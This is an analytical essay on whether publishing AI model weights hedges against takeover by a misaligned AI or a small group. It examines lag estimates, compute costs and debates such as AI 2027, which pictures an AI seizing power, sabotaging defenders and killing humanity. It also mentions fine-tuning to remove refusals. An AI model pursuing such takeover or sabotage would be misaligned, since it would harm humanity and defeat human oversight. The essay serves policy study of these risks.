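# Open release of model weights as a hedge against takeover by one AI system

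## What releasing weights is supposed to prevent

Open release of model weights means publishing a trained AI model so that anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and change it. Most people who favour the practice do so because users pay less, researchers can look inside the model, and businesses do not depend on a single supplier. Some supporters also fear that one AI system, or a few people in control of one, could get so far ahead that nobody else could resist. They think that spreading capable models widely would prevent this, because an AI system that turned on people would face many others of similar strength, and a company or government that tried to use AI to rule would face opponents with AI of their own.

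On this view, releasing a model's weights is a hedge. The publisher accepts a fairly certain harm, since criminals and hostile states can download the model too, in return for protection against something less likely and far worse. How well the release protects depends on the danger in question, which people who make the argument often leave vague.

### The terms

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model without permission. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers a model open if its weights are publicly available. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. Such a model need not be "open source",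 a label for software that meets ten set criteria. CSET gives Meta's Llama 2 as an example of a model with public weights whose licence does not meet all of them.

Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. A hospital might do this to adapt the model to its own records, and a criminal might do it to remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The developer cannot stop either of them or take the weights back.

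A closed model's weights stay with its developer. The developer may let outsiders use the model through a service such as ChatGPT, where it can monitor their use, refuse requests and close accounts. It may also keep the model for its own staff. The frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time, includes these internal models.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, whether a state, a group of people or an AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used both terms in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* to analyse how openness would affect the long-run future. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could use it to set up a singleton, but states could also create one by agreement, without anyone dominating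 the others.

### Takeover by an AI and capture by a small group

The case for release often merges two dangers. One is takeover by a misaligned AI, in which a system pursuing aims that its developer and users did not intend seizes power for itself. The other is capture by a small group, in which a few executives, officials or officers have sole control of an obedient AI and use it to take over one or more states. Bostrom calls the task of avoiding the first danger the "control problem", which is how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend. He calls the task of avoiding the second the "political problem", which is how to ensure that the people whom such systems empower use them for the common good.

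Releasing weights may help more against a coup by a small group than against a takeover by a misaligned AI. If a group tried to seize power with an obedient model, its opponents might be able to resist with a copy of that model, because it would obey whoever runs it. People resisting a misaligned AI could not rely on a copy of it in the same way, since the copy may have the same unintended aims. Evidence that a release would make a coup harder therefore does not show that it would also make an AI takeover harder.

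A coup by people can also make a takeover by AI easier. Plotters who replace human officers and officials with AI systems have few people left to check what those systems are doing, so they have to trust the systems. If that trust is misplaced, the systems may be able to take power themselves.

### How exclusive access helps a small group

Anyone who wants to seize a state has so far needed the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to control the streets, officials have to run the ministries, and technicians have to keep the power and telephones working. Any of them can refuse, stall, resign or warn somebody. With obedient AI systems able to do this work, plotters would depend much less on people who could resist in these ways.

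The plotters can still be stopped if the army, the police, rival companies and foreign governments have AI systems as good as theirs, and use them to notice the plot, repair the networks under attack and organise resistance. If only the plotters have such systems, they can plan, hack and design weapons at a level that nobody else can match, and the institutions that normally hold them in check all fall behind at once. Secrecy adds to the advantage because people who have never used a model do not know what it can do, and so have little reason to prepare for it.

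A company could also be the group with exclusive access. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a researcher at the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued that people inside the developer can use the full model for anything, while the public gets a narrow service that the company controls. Insiders can fine-tune the model, study its internal workings, and use it to build the next model faster than outsiders could, so their lead tends to grow. Howard thought that such groups might become more powerful than any state.

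In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted a policy under which its service could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. It reversed the policy after researchers objected. The episode fell far short of a takeover, but it is a mild example of what control over access allows. Users of a closed service depend on the owner's restraint in a way that someone with the weights does not. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski objected less to the policy than to Anthropic's belief that the decision was its to make. He proposes a well-funded research commons and expressly rejects openness at all costs, so it is possible to share the worry about exclusive access without accepting release as the remedy.

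A small group that means to seize power will not publish its best model, so the hedge relies on someone else. A well-meaning developer could publish before such a group gains control of it, a rival could publish a model that is nearly as good, or a government could compel publication.

### Preventing capture and preventing a singleton

Supporters of release sometimes describe their aim as keeping power spread out. Bostrom shows that this covers two aims, preventing capture and preventing a singleton, and that a reasonable person might want only one of them. Capture means that narrow interests decide the future. A singleton means that the world has solved its largest coordination problems and can act as one, and many people's wishes could shape how it acts. Someone could therefore oppose capture and hope for a singleton. Capture could also happen without a singleton, for example if a junta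 used AI to take over a single middle-sized country.

Bostrom expects openness to make both capture and a singleton less likely. He considers the first effect attractive but the second possibly catastrophic, because some future technology may heavily favour attack over defence. For example, engineering a destructive microbe might become cheap while protection against it remains ruinously expensive. In a world with many independent powers, one of them would sooner or later release the microbe through accident, blackmail, war or malice. A world able to coordinate could prevent this. On this account, releasing weights might fully prevent domination by one AI system and still leave everyone exposed to a catastrophe of this kind.

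Openness may not always lower the risk of capture. Bostrom argues that its effect depends on what limits AI development. If the limit is hardware, shared knowledge leaves computing power as the main source of advantage, so influence goes to those who already have wealth or government power. If the limit is a missing idea, shared knowledge lets a small team add the last insight to everyone else's work and win, whereas a closed race would have favoured large organisations. He was writing mainly about published science and source code. The small-team scenario looks less plausible for today's models, because training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, according to Konwinski, and downloading finished weights does not provide that money.

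### The argument as five premises

Stated in full, the case for release as a hedge needs five claims to be true.

1. Others obtain the model in time. It has to reach them before the leader, meaning the developer or AI system furthest ahead, has a lead that nobody can answer.
2. They can run it at scale. A file of weights protects nobody without the computers to run many copies of the model at a useful speed.
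3. It helps them defend. The people who would resist a takeover have to gain more from the model than the people or systems attempting one.
4. The copies act independently. They must not fail together, take the leader's side together, or share a flaw that the leader can exploit.
5. The added dangers are smaller than the danger removed. Release also equips criminals, hostile states and careless users, and the protection has to be worth more than that.

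Premises 1 to 4 work like links in a chain. Let *p* be the chance of a takeover if nobody releases the model, and let *q*₁ to *q*₄ be the chances that premises 1 to 4 hold, each given that the ones before it do. If a release that meets all four conditions prevents the takeover, and any other release does nothing, then the release lowers the chance of takeover by

*p* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃ × *q*₄.

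In an invented example where *p* is 10 per cent and each *q* is 0.7, the four premises hold together about 24 per cent of the time, and the release removes 2.4 percentage points of risk. Premise 5 is then true only if the release adds less than 2.4 points of comparably bad risk elsewhere. If each *q* is 0.9, the benefit rises to about 6.6 points. This calculation is simplified, because a model that arrives late or runs slowly may still do some good. Even so, moderate confidence in every step can leave little confidence in the whole. The calculation has to be done separately for AI takeover and for capture by a small group, because the values may differ a good deal.

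The following sections test these premises one at a time, in order. Premise 5 has two sections because a release can add unsupervised AI agents and can also make it harder for a leading developer to pause.

### Who has made the argument

The argument dates from about the time OpenAI was founded, in December 2015, as a non-profit laboratory with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. OpenAI (2015) announced that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and that it would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), which appeared the next day, quotes the sentence as ending "as is possible safely". The word "safely" is absent from OpenAI's page today. With it, the founders were promising to distribute AI only up to the point where doing so becomes dangerous.

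Musk and Altman explained their thinking that same month in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which the Slate Star Codex blog essay *Should AI Be Open?* quotes at length. Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few. Levy asked whether open AI might also empower a villain, a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He saw this as a protection against both AI takeover and capture by a small group, because he feared that a single AI of overwhelming power could go wrong or fall into the villain's hands with nothing to counteract it.

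The essay is skeptical that open release would prevent a takeover. It concedes that if AI improves slowly and people can control it easily, broad distribution stops anyone from exploiting sole possession of it. But AI might instead go from modest to superhuman ability within weeks (a "hard takeoff"), leaving no period in which everybody had an AI and could use it to restrain the others. And if safe AI takes longer to build than unsafe AI, publishing the methods lets the most careless developer determine how fast AI advances.

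OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, addressed this objection in an email to Musk, Altman and their colleague Greg Brockman in early January 2016. He conceded that open-sourcing everything could help an unscrupulous actor with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. As AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". OpenAI later published the email in its legal dispute with Musk, and Fortune (2024) reported that Musk had agreed. So within weeks of the founding announcement, the people who had made the argument for openness most publicly were treating it as valid only for an early stage of AI.

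Howard revived the argument in July 2023 in reply to a white paper that proposed standards and possibly licences for frontier developers. He argued that a general-purpose model, like a pen or a computer, can always be used for harm, so a regulator who insists on guaranteed safety has to keep the weights from the public. Only a few companies would then have the full model, along with anyone rich enough to train a rival or unscrupulous enough to steal one. Howard preferred to give everyone access because he thought that most people would use AI to create and protect, and that a wide range of experts with the same tools would find and counter threats better than one company could.

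Howard's concern was capture by a small group. He treats AI takeover mainly as a frightening idea that pushes people into bad policy, and he says there is time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1 per cent. Progress since then has made that figure hard to defend. His view of theft also weakens his case about monopoly. If models leak as easily as he says, no group keeps exclusive access for long, and monopoly is less to be feared. Howard answers that stolen models would go to the rich and the ruthless, not to the public, which is plausible soon after a theft but less so once copies circulate.

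By June 2026 Howard was writing about the use of AI to improve AI. In a thread that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Howard suggested that anyone who wants to slow this process should bar the lab with the best model from using it for frontier research, while giving everyone else access. Howard wrote that Anthropic was doing the opposite and so creating a "dangerous power imbalance". Howard does not want to slow the process, and wants as many people as possible to take part in it.

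The argument reached its largest audience a month later, through an industry letter dated 24 July 2026, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models, signed a few days after the others, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Axios traces the letter to talk in Washington of action against Chinese open-weight models and to the release of one such model, Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

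The signatories warn that keeping advanced AI behind a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a few providers. They also acknowledge that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Only two of the letter's ten paragraphs deal with safety and security, and the failures they describe are break-ins, misuse and faults that outsiders cannot detect. The rest is about competition, cost, customers' control over their own data and American leadership. The signatories do not claim that open weights would stop an AI or a small group from seizing power. The letter shows that a large part of the industry wants open weights to remain legal, but not that it supports releasing them as a hedge against takeover.

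Anthropic had not signed the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and regarded those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and called for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

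Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August follow-up to the 2015 essay by the same writer, is neutral on open weights rather than opposed. It explains that the early critics wrongly pictured advanced AI as an algorithm that would let anyone who obtained it become a frontier laboratory overnight. In practice, progress has depended on computing power and training, and people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it as its makers can. This makes open release less frightening than it seemed in 2015, but also less protective, because the people who are supposed to hold the leader in check receive a finished model while the leader is already training the next one.

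## Compare how far open models lag with how fast the leader improves

People who discuss whether open release comes in time usually cite how many months the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, but that number means little without the leader's rate of improvement. A six-month lag that matters little when the leader improves slowly could be decisive if the leader improved many times faster.

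### What a lag in months is worth

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every *d* months, and the best open model is as capable as the leader was *L* months ago. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the open model. With a lag of six months, the leader is twice as capable if its capability doubles every six months, 8 times as capable if it doubles every two months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

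The formula needs a measure of capability that can sensibly double, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, counted in the hours a skilled person would need for them. *The state of open source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open source, estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models trail by 4.4 months. The leader's advantage is then 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74. When the best closed model could finish 12-hour tasks half of the time, the best open model could do the same with tasks of about seven hours. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a doubling time of eight months in some areas, so a six-month lag would give the leader an advantage of about 1.7. At these speeds, an open model is clearly weaker than the leader's, but not hopelessly so.

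A factor of 1.7 can still mean a large difference in what people can do, because some abilities are of little use until a model passes a threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help, and gave access only to trusted defenders. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, was also strong at this. For practical purposes, people who relied on open weights did not have this ability until a model of that kind arrived.

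The calculation changes if progress itself speeds up. A simple way to model this is to set capability at time *t* to *K*/(*T* − *t*), where *K* is a constant and *T* is the date at which the formula gives infinity. No real system would get that far, but the curve is a fair picture of the approach to very rapid growth. An open model that is *L* months behind has a capability of *K*/(*T* − *t* + *L*), so the leader is ahead by a factor of

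(*T* − *t* + *L*)/(*T* − *t*).

With a six-month lag, this factor is 1.5 when *T* is 12 months away, 3 at three months and 7 at one month. It grows even though open developers have not slowed down and still lag by six months.

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, made the same point in a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially, he said, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. His worst case is a sudden leap, such as an algorithm that multiplies the value of existing computers by 100. The first developer to find it could immediately use it to find other improvements before anyone else.

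A lag measured during steady progress is therefore a poor guide to the lag during explosive progress. This is a problem for using open release as a hedge, because an AI takeover seems most likely when progress is explosive.

### How far behind open models are

Most researchers measure the lag by taking the score of the best open-weight model, finding when a closed model first reached that score, and counting the time between the two releases. They differ in the tests they use and the models they compare.

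The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into its Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used this index to compare the best open and closed models since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) made a similar comparison in December with another combined index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

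In April, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks are not public. CAISI used a statistical method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis published online in 2026, covers 17 benchmarks and separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to have seen.

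Two other measurements cover only hacking and computer security. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses short technical tasks and longer simulated attacks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report results from a version of Epoch's index built from cybersecurity tests.

| Source | Date | Abilities covered | Lag of the best open models |
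|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General, five fields | About 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | General | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private tests |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

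### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread in estimates of the lag comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with closed models that were about two months old, whereas CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On a set of public competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5, the best model CAISI tested, scored 100. On a non-public test that involved rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

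On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above V4 Pro, which came out in the same month, so its odds are about 12 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

Developers can raise their scores on public tests by training on similar problems or by leaving the test questions in their training data. This probably explains much of why *How far behind are open models?* found a gap almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. The paper speculates that the gap is even larger in real work, because closed developers have more paying customers to learn from and focus less on benchmark scores.

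The private figures may also be too high. To keep questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and hosting errors can lower the scores. Closed developers have also had access to parts of some supposedly private tests. OpenAI, for example, paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and has access to most of its problems. The private tests are still the better guide, since a model used to resist a takeover will face problems nobody has published, but eight to ten months is only a rough estimate.

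The lag also depends on the kind of task. UK AISI found that on short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking at the time of testing, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations of this kind. If open models are generally further behind on long tasks that they must plan for themselves, the longer lag is the one to use, because resisting a capable AI would involve a lot of such work.

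It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. UK AISI put it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since found it to be narrower. Edwards and Emberson found a slightly larger gap than the three months Epoch had reported the previous October, and *How far behind are open models?* reports that the gap has grown since January 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 came out.

Extending a trend line is even less reliable. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended a line through the lags on one popular index until it reached zero on that date. Dborin made the prediction partly as a joke and pointed out that the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

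### Why the figures are too low

All of these measurements start from the date outsiders first get access to a closed model. By then the developer's staff may have been using it for months, and they may already have a better one. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This matters a good deal for takeover risk because a small group inside a company would use the best model it had, and a misaligned AI might act before anyone released it.

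If the leader uses its models internally for *u* months before release, the true lag is *L* + *u*. With a public lag of four months, an internal period of three months and Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months, counting internal use raises the estimate of the leader's advantage from about 1.7 times to about 2.4 times. The three-month figure is invented, and outsiders have no reliable way to measure the real one. Open developers also hold models back before release, but nobody else can use those models for defence until the weights are released.

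The measured lag is how long ago closed models were as good as open models are today. Someone relying on the hedge needs to know how long open models will take to become as good as closed models are today. These two lags are the same only if everyone advances at a steady pace. If the leader has doubled its speed and the others have not, a six-month lag looking back becomes a 12-month lag looking forward, because the others need a year to cover what the leader covered in six months.

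### How quickly the benefit of a release wears off

Even an excellent open release narrows the gap only temporarily. On 4 November 2026, Moonshot, another Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, a model Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. Within a week of Moonshot's release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had also set a record on Epoch's index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

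The lag therefore grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model, so the figure that a developer quotes on release day is the lowest for that model. If better open models come out every *m* days and each is *L* days behind when it appears, the lag averages *L* + *m*/2 and reaches *L* + *m* just before the next release. Moonshot had planned to publish its previous model, Kimi K3, by 27 July, about 100 days before K3.1 Pro. If the next advance also takes 100 days, a lag that starts at 64 days will average 114 and peak at 164.

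American open models are further behind. Raschka estimates that Amazon's Ergo, the best of them, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. A government that will not let its agencies use Chinese models for defence has to plan for that lag.

In the most favorable case, the leader publishes its own best model. On that day the lag is zero, and everyone who can run the model has what the leader has. But the leader then trains its next model, and few who downloaded the weights can afford to do the same. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as its published model after six months and four times as capable after a year.

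Mozilla presents it as encouraging that the gap "resets every release cycle". This is also a reason for caution, because the hedge lasts only as long as somebody with a nearly equal model keeps publishing weights. One past release, however good, is weak evidence that the next will come in time.

### Faster progress at the leading developers

The best recent evidence of how fast the leader is improving comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. At that rate, a six-month lag represents as much progress as a one-year lag did in that earlier period.

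The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores showed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also points out that most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

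METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI itself, and thinks that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. If that is right, the leader knows things about speeding up development that its followers do not, and publishing a finished model's weights would not necessarily reveal them.

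The hedge depends partly on whether the followers speed up too. If both sides double their pace and the open developers need the same amount of progress to catch up, the lag in months should halve and the leader's advantage should stay the same. If the leader doubles its pace and the lag in months stays the same, the advantage is squared, so a factor of 1.7 becomes about 3. The general lag was about three months both in October 2025 on Epoch's index and in December 2026 on the one Raschka used. The two indexes are not directly comparable, but there is no sign that the lag has halved, so the gap in capability has probably widened somewhat.

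A single increase in the speed of AI research does not guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, but improvements also become harder to find. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, at a speed proportional to their own capability, and that each doubling of the total research ever done multiplies capability by 2^*r*. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of capability takes about 79 per cent as long as the one before, and progress keeps accelerating. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion, because better software drives it without new chips. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the one before, and progress slows.

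Nobody knows which case applies, and METR's estimate is consistent with both. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Thomas Kwa of METR gives a reason for caution in an analysis of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers. If a researcher spends half their time writing code and the other half on work that nothing can replace, even instant coding can at most double their output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

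### Whether a six-month lag is too long

The most direct debate about how much lag is safe took place in July 2025, over a scenario called *AI 2027*. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, imagines an American company, OpenBrain, whose AI speeds up its own research until it is far more capable than any human. In one of the two endings, the company wrongly believes the AI is safe, and the AI kills most or all of humanity.

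Buterin accepted the timetable for the sake of argument but doubted the ending. If the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he wrote, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors and air filters against engineered diseases. Commenting on this reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that a rival company with a well-behaved AI could defeat any particular plan of attack. But he feared that defenders six months behind would lose, because a much more capable AI could think of a plan they had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier even during an intelligence explosion. At least one of them would also need an AI that was not misaligned, and he expected the extra work of making one to delay a company by more than three months.

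The researcher Tom Davidson replied that a lag of six months seemed fine, because building large-scale physical infrastructure takes years. An AI would need power stations, chip factories and robots to maintain them before it could operate without people. If building these takes three years and the defenders are six months behind, the defenders will reach the AI's present level two and a half years before the infrastructure is finished. Davidson saw this as a reason not to merge all advanced AI development into a single project.

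His reply is strong against an AI that reveals its intentions early and has to build everything against opposition. It is weaker against the AI in the scenario, because the company and the US government trust that AI and would build its factories for it. The years of construction would then help the defenders only if somebody realised what was happening. Kokotajlo also suggested that the leading AI might use its lead to prevent rivals from existing, by arranging a merger or by putting other companies out of business with better products. The leader also keeps improving during construction, so defenders who reach its old level are still behind. They may still win if stopping a factory is much easier than building one.

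Davidson's reply is also less reassuring about a small group taking over an existing state, because the group would not have to build an army or a power grid. A coup can be over in days, so if exclusive access to a model gave plotters a decisive advantage, a lead of a few months could be more than enough, however long factories take to build.

*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models … Don't Include Open Source AI* objected that everyone would have open models as capable as the scenario's most frightening ones a year later, yet the story never mentions them. Kokotajlo replied, without claiming to be confident, that by then many superintelligent systems would be working in the economy and the military, and would probably find and stop anyone who used an older model to build a weapon. If he is right, old open models would be too weak to do much harm in such a world, but also too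 weak to restrain the leader.

Some of this can be tested. Kokotajlo's view would gain support if the leader's progress kept accelerating while the lag of open models stayed the same in months, or if companies began to keep their best models private for longer. It would also gain support if current models reliably defeated six-month-old ones in realistic contests, such as attacking and defending a computer network with equal computing power. Davidson's view would gain support if the older models usually withstood the newer ones in such contests, if the speed-up at the leading companies faded as other bottlenecks appeared, or if factories and power stations still took years to build when advanced AI did the planning.

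The evidence so far does not clearly favor either side. On general benchmarks, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the public frontier at release, within the three months that would have made Kokotajlo more hopeful. But the lag is longer on private tests and long tasks, and longer still if the leader's unreleased models are counted. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the frontier in hacking. Kokotajlo's condition also applied to the middle of an intelligence explosion, when each month of lag would matter far more than it does now.

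## Find out who can run a released model, and at what scale

Even a model released in time protects only people who have the computers to run it. Downloading the weights costs almost nothing, but running one copy takes an expensive server, running thousands takes a data centre, and training a better model takes a very large data centre and months of experiments.

### What one copy needs

Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026, is a good example of what a model near the frontier demands. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, describes 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) in a 4-bit format. Eight bits make a byte, so the weights should fill

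2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The actual files come to about 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Lambda. They are larger partly because Moonshot kept some parts of the model at higher precision, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* reports from the model's configuration file. The 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for every group of 32 weights.

All of this has to fit in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model, with room left for the text the model is processing. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, says that K3 barely fits in one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which together hold a little over 2 terabytes. It needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200 chips, or two servers. An engineer's account, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on two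 servers with still older H200 chips, where the weights took up 103 of each chip's 141 gigabytes.

Renting an Nvidia B300 chip costs $7.19 an hour, according to a market index quoted alongside The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Renting a server with eight of them would cost about $58 an hour, or about $500,000 for a year of continuous use. The server would draw roughly 15 kilowatts at full load, about as much as a dozen American homes. A hospital, a university or a medium-sized company could manage that, but most households could not.

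Running K3 on a single server is also inefficient. vLLM measured K3 writing 118 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for one user. An AI agent writing at this speed all day would produce about 10 million tokens. Moonshot's own service charges about $150 for that output, not counting the text the agent reads. Renting the server costs about $1,400 a day, so it is cheaper than Moonshot's service only if it keeps at least nine such agents busy. Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more accelerators, because large groups of chips serve many users far more efficiently.

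In ordinary times, most people will find it cheaper to use an open model through somebody else's service than to buy the hardware to run it. This weakens the hedge, because if the service fails or its owner sides with those attempting a takeover, a copy of the weights is little help to people without the hardware.

### How many copies different holders could run

As of November 2026, the largest AI data centre is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. At 15 kilowatts per server, that is enough for about 69,000 servers, each running one copy of K3. The table compares this data centre with an invented hospital and an invented small state, and values all their chips at the same rental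 price.

| Holder | Power for servers | Copies of Kimi K3 | Yearly rent for the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (invented) | 30 kilowatts | 2 | $1 million |
| Small state (invented) | 3 megawatts | 200 | $100 million |
| Largest data centre | 1,037 megawatts | About 69,000 | $35 billion |

The last row is a rough estimate because New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips, and because Epoch AI says that about 80 per cent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which here means 49,000 to 97,000 copies. Each copy can work on several tasks at once, so the number of agents would be higher in every row. Neither point changes the comparison much, because the small state would have about one copy for every 350 at the largest site, and a company at the frontier may use several sites.

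The gap also widens unless the smaller holders keep buying servers. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, if a state buys servers only once, their computing power relative to the largest site's will fall by about 70 per cent within a year.

The leader has rivals of similar size. The next two sites on Epoch AI's list, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, are tied to SpaceX and OpenAI. But these companies already have advanced models, so an open release adds little to their ability to resist. It adds more for organizations that have many chips but no comparable model of their own, and most of the benefit would go to them. Some cloud companies and national governments are in this position. Anyone judging a release should therefore try to identify these organizations and assess whether they could quickly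 switch their chips to the new model, since this matters much more than a million downloads by people with laptops.

Smaller holders could rent more computers in an emergency. Renting a hundred eight-chip servers for a week would cost about $1 million at the price above. This works if there is spare capacity and its owner agrees to rent it, but in a crisis many others would want the same chips, and the owner might be one of the plotters. Renters would still depend on whoever owns the chips, even though open weights free them from depending on the company that made the model.

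### Hardware as the source of advantage

These figures fit Bostrom's argument that shared knowledge makes hardware the main source of advantage, and so favours those who are already rich or powerful. He thought this might reassure some people, because a small company could find a breakthrough that nobody else has, but would struggle to acquire most of the world's computers unnoticed. Someone who mainly fears a takeover by an obscure laboratory might therefore prefer a world in which hardware is the main advantage. It is less reassuring to anyone who fears a head of government or the owners of the largest data centres, who already have the hardware.

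He made an exception for the case where only one idea is missing, in which openness helps small teams. He expected a group's chance of winning to be roughly proportional to its size in open development, and to rise faster than its size in closed development. If the chance in closed development rose with the square of a group's size, a group of 1,000 people would be 100 times as likely to win as a group of 100. In open development, it would be about 10 times as likely.

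The exception looks narrower now that AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Moonshot reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on speeding up the model's calculations. If running more copies produces more ideas, whoever owns the most chips also has an advantage in ideas. A small team could still find something everyone else missed, but it would have to keep the discovery secret, or the leader would apply it to far more hardware.

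### Using a model and improving on it

Scott Alexander, the writer of Astral Codex Ten, now believes, as mentioned earlier, that people can use open weights but not improve on them. A rough calculation supports him. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter for every token of training text, and K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to SemiAnalysis. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is an invented figure, it needed

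6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ calculations.

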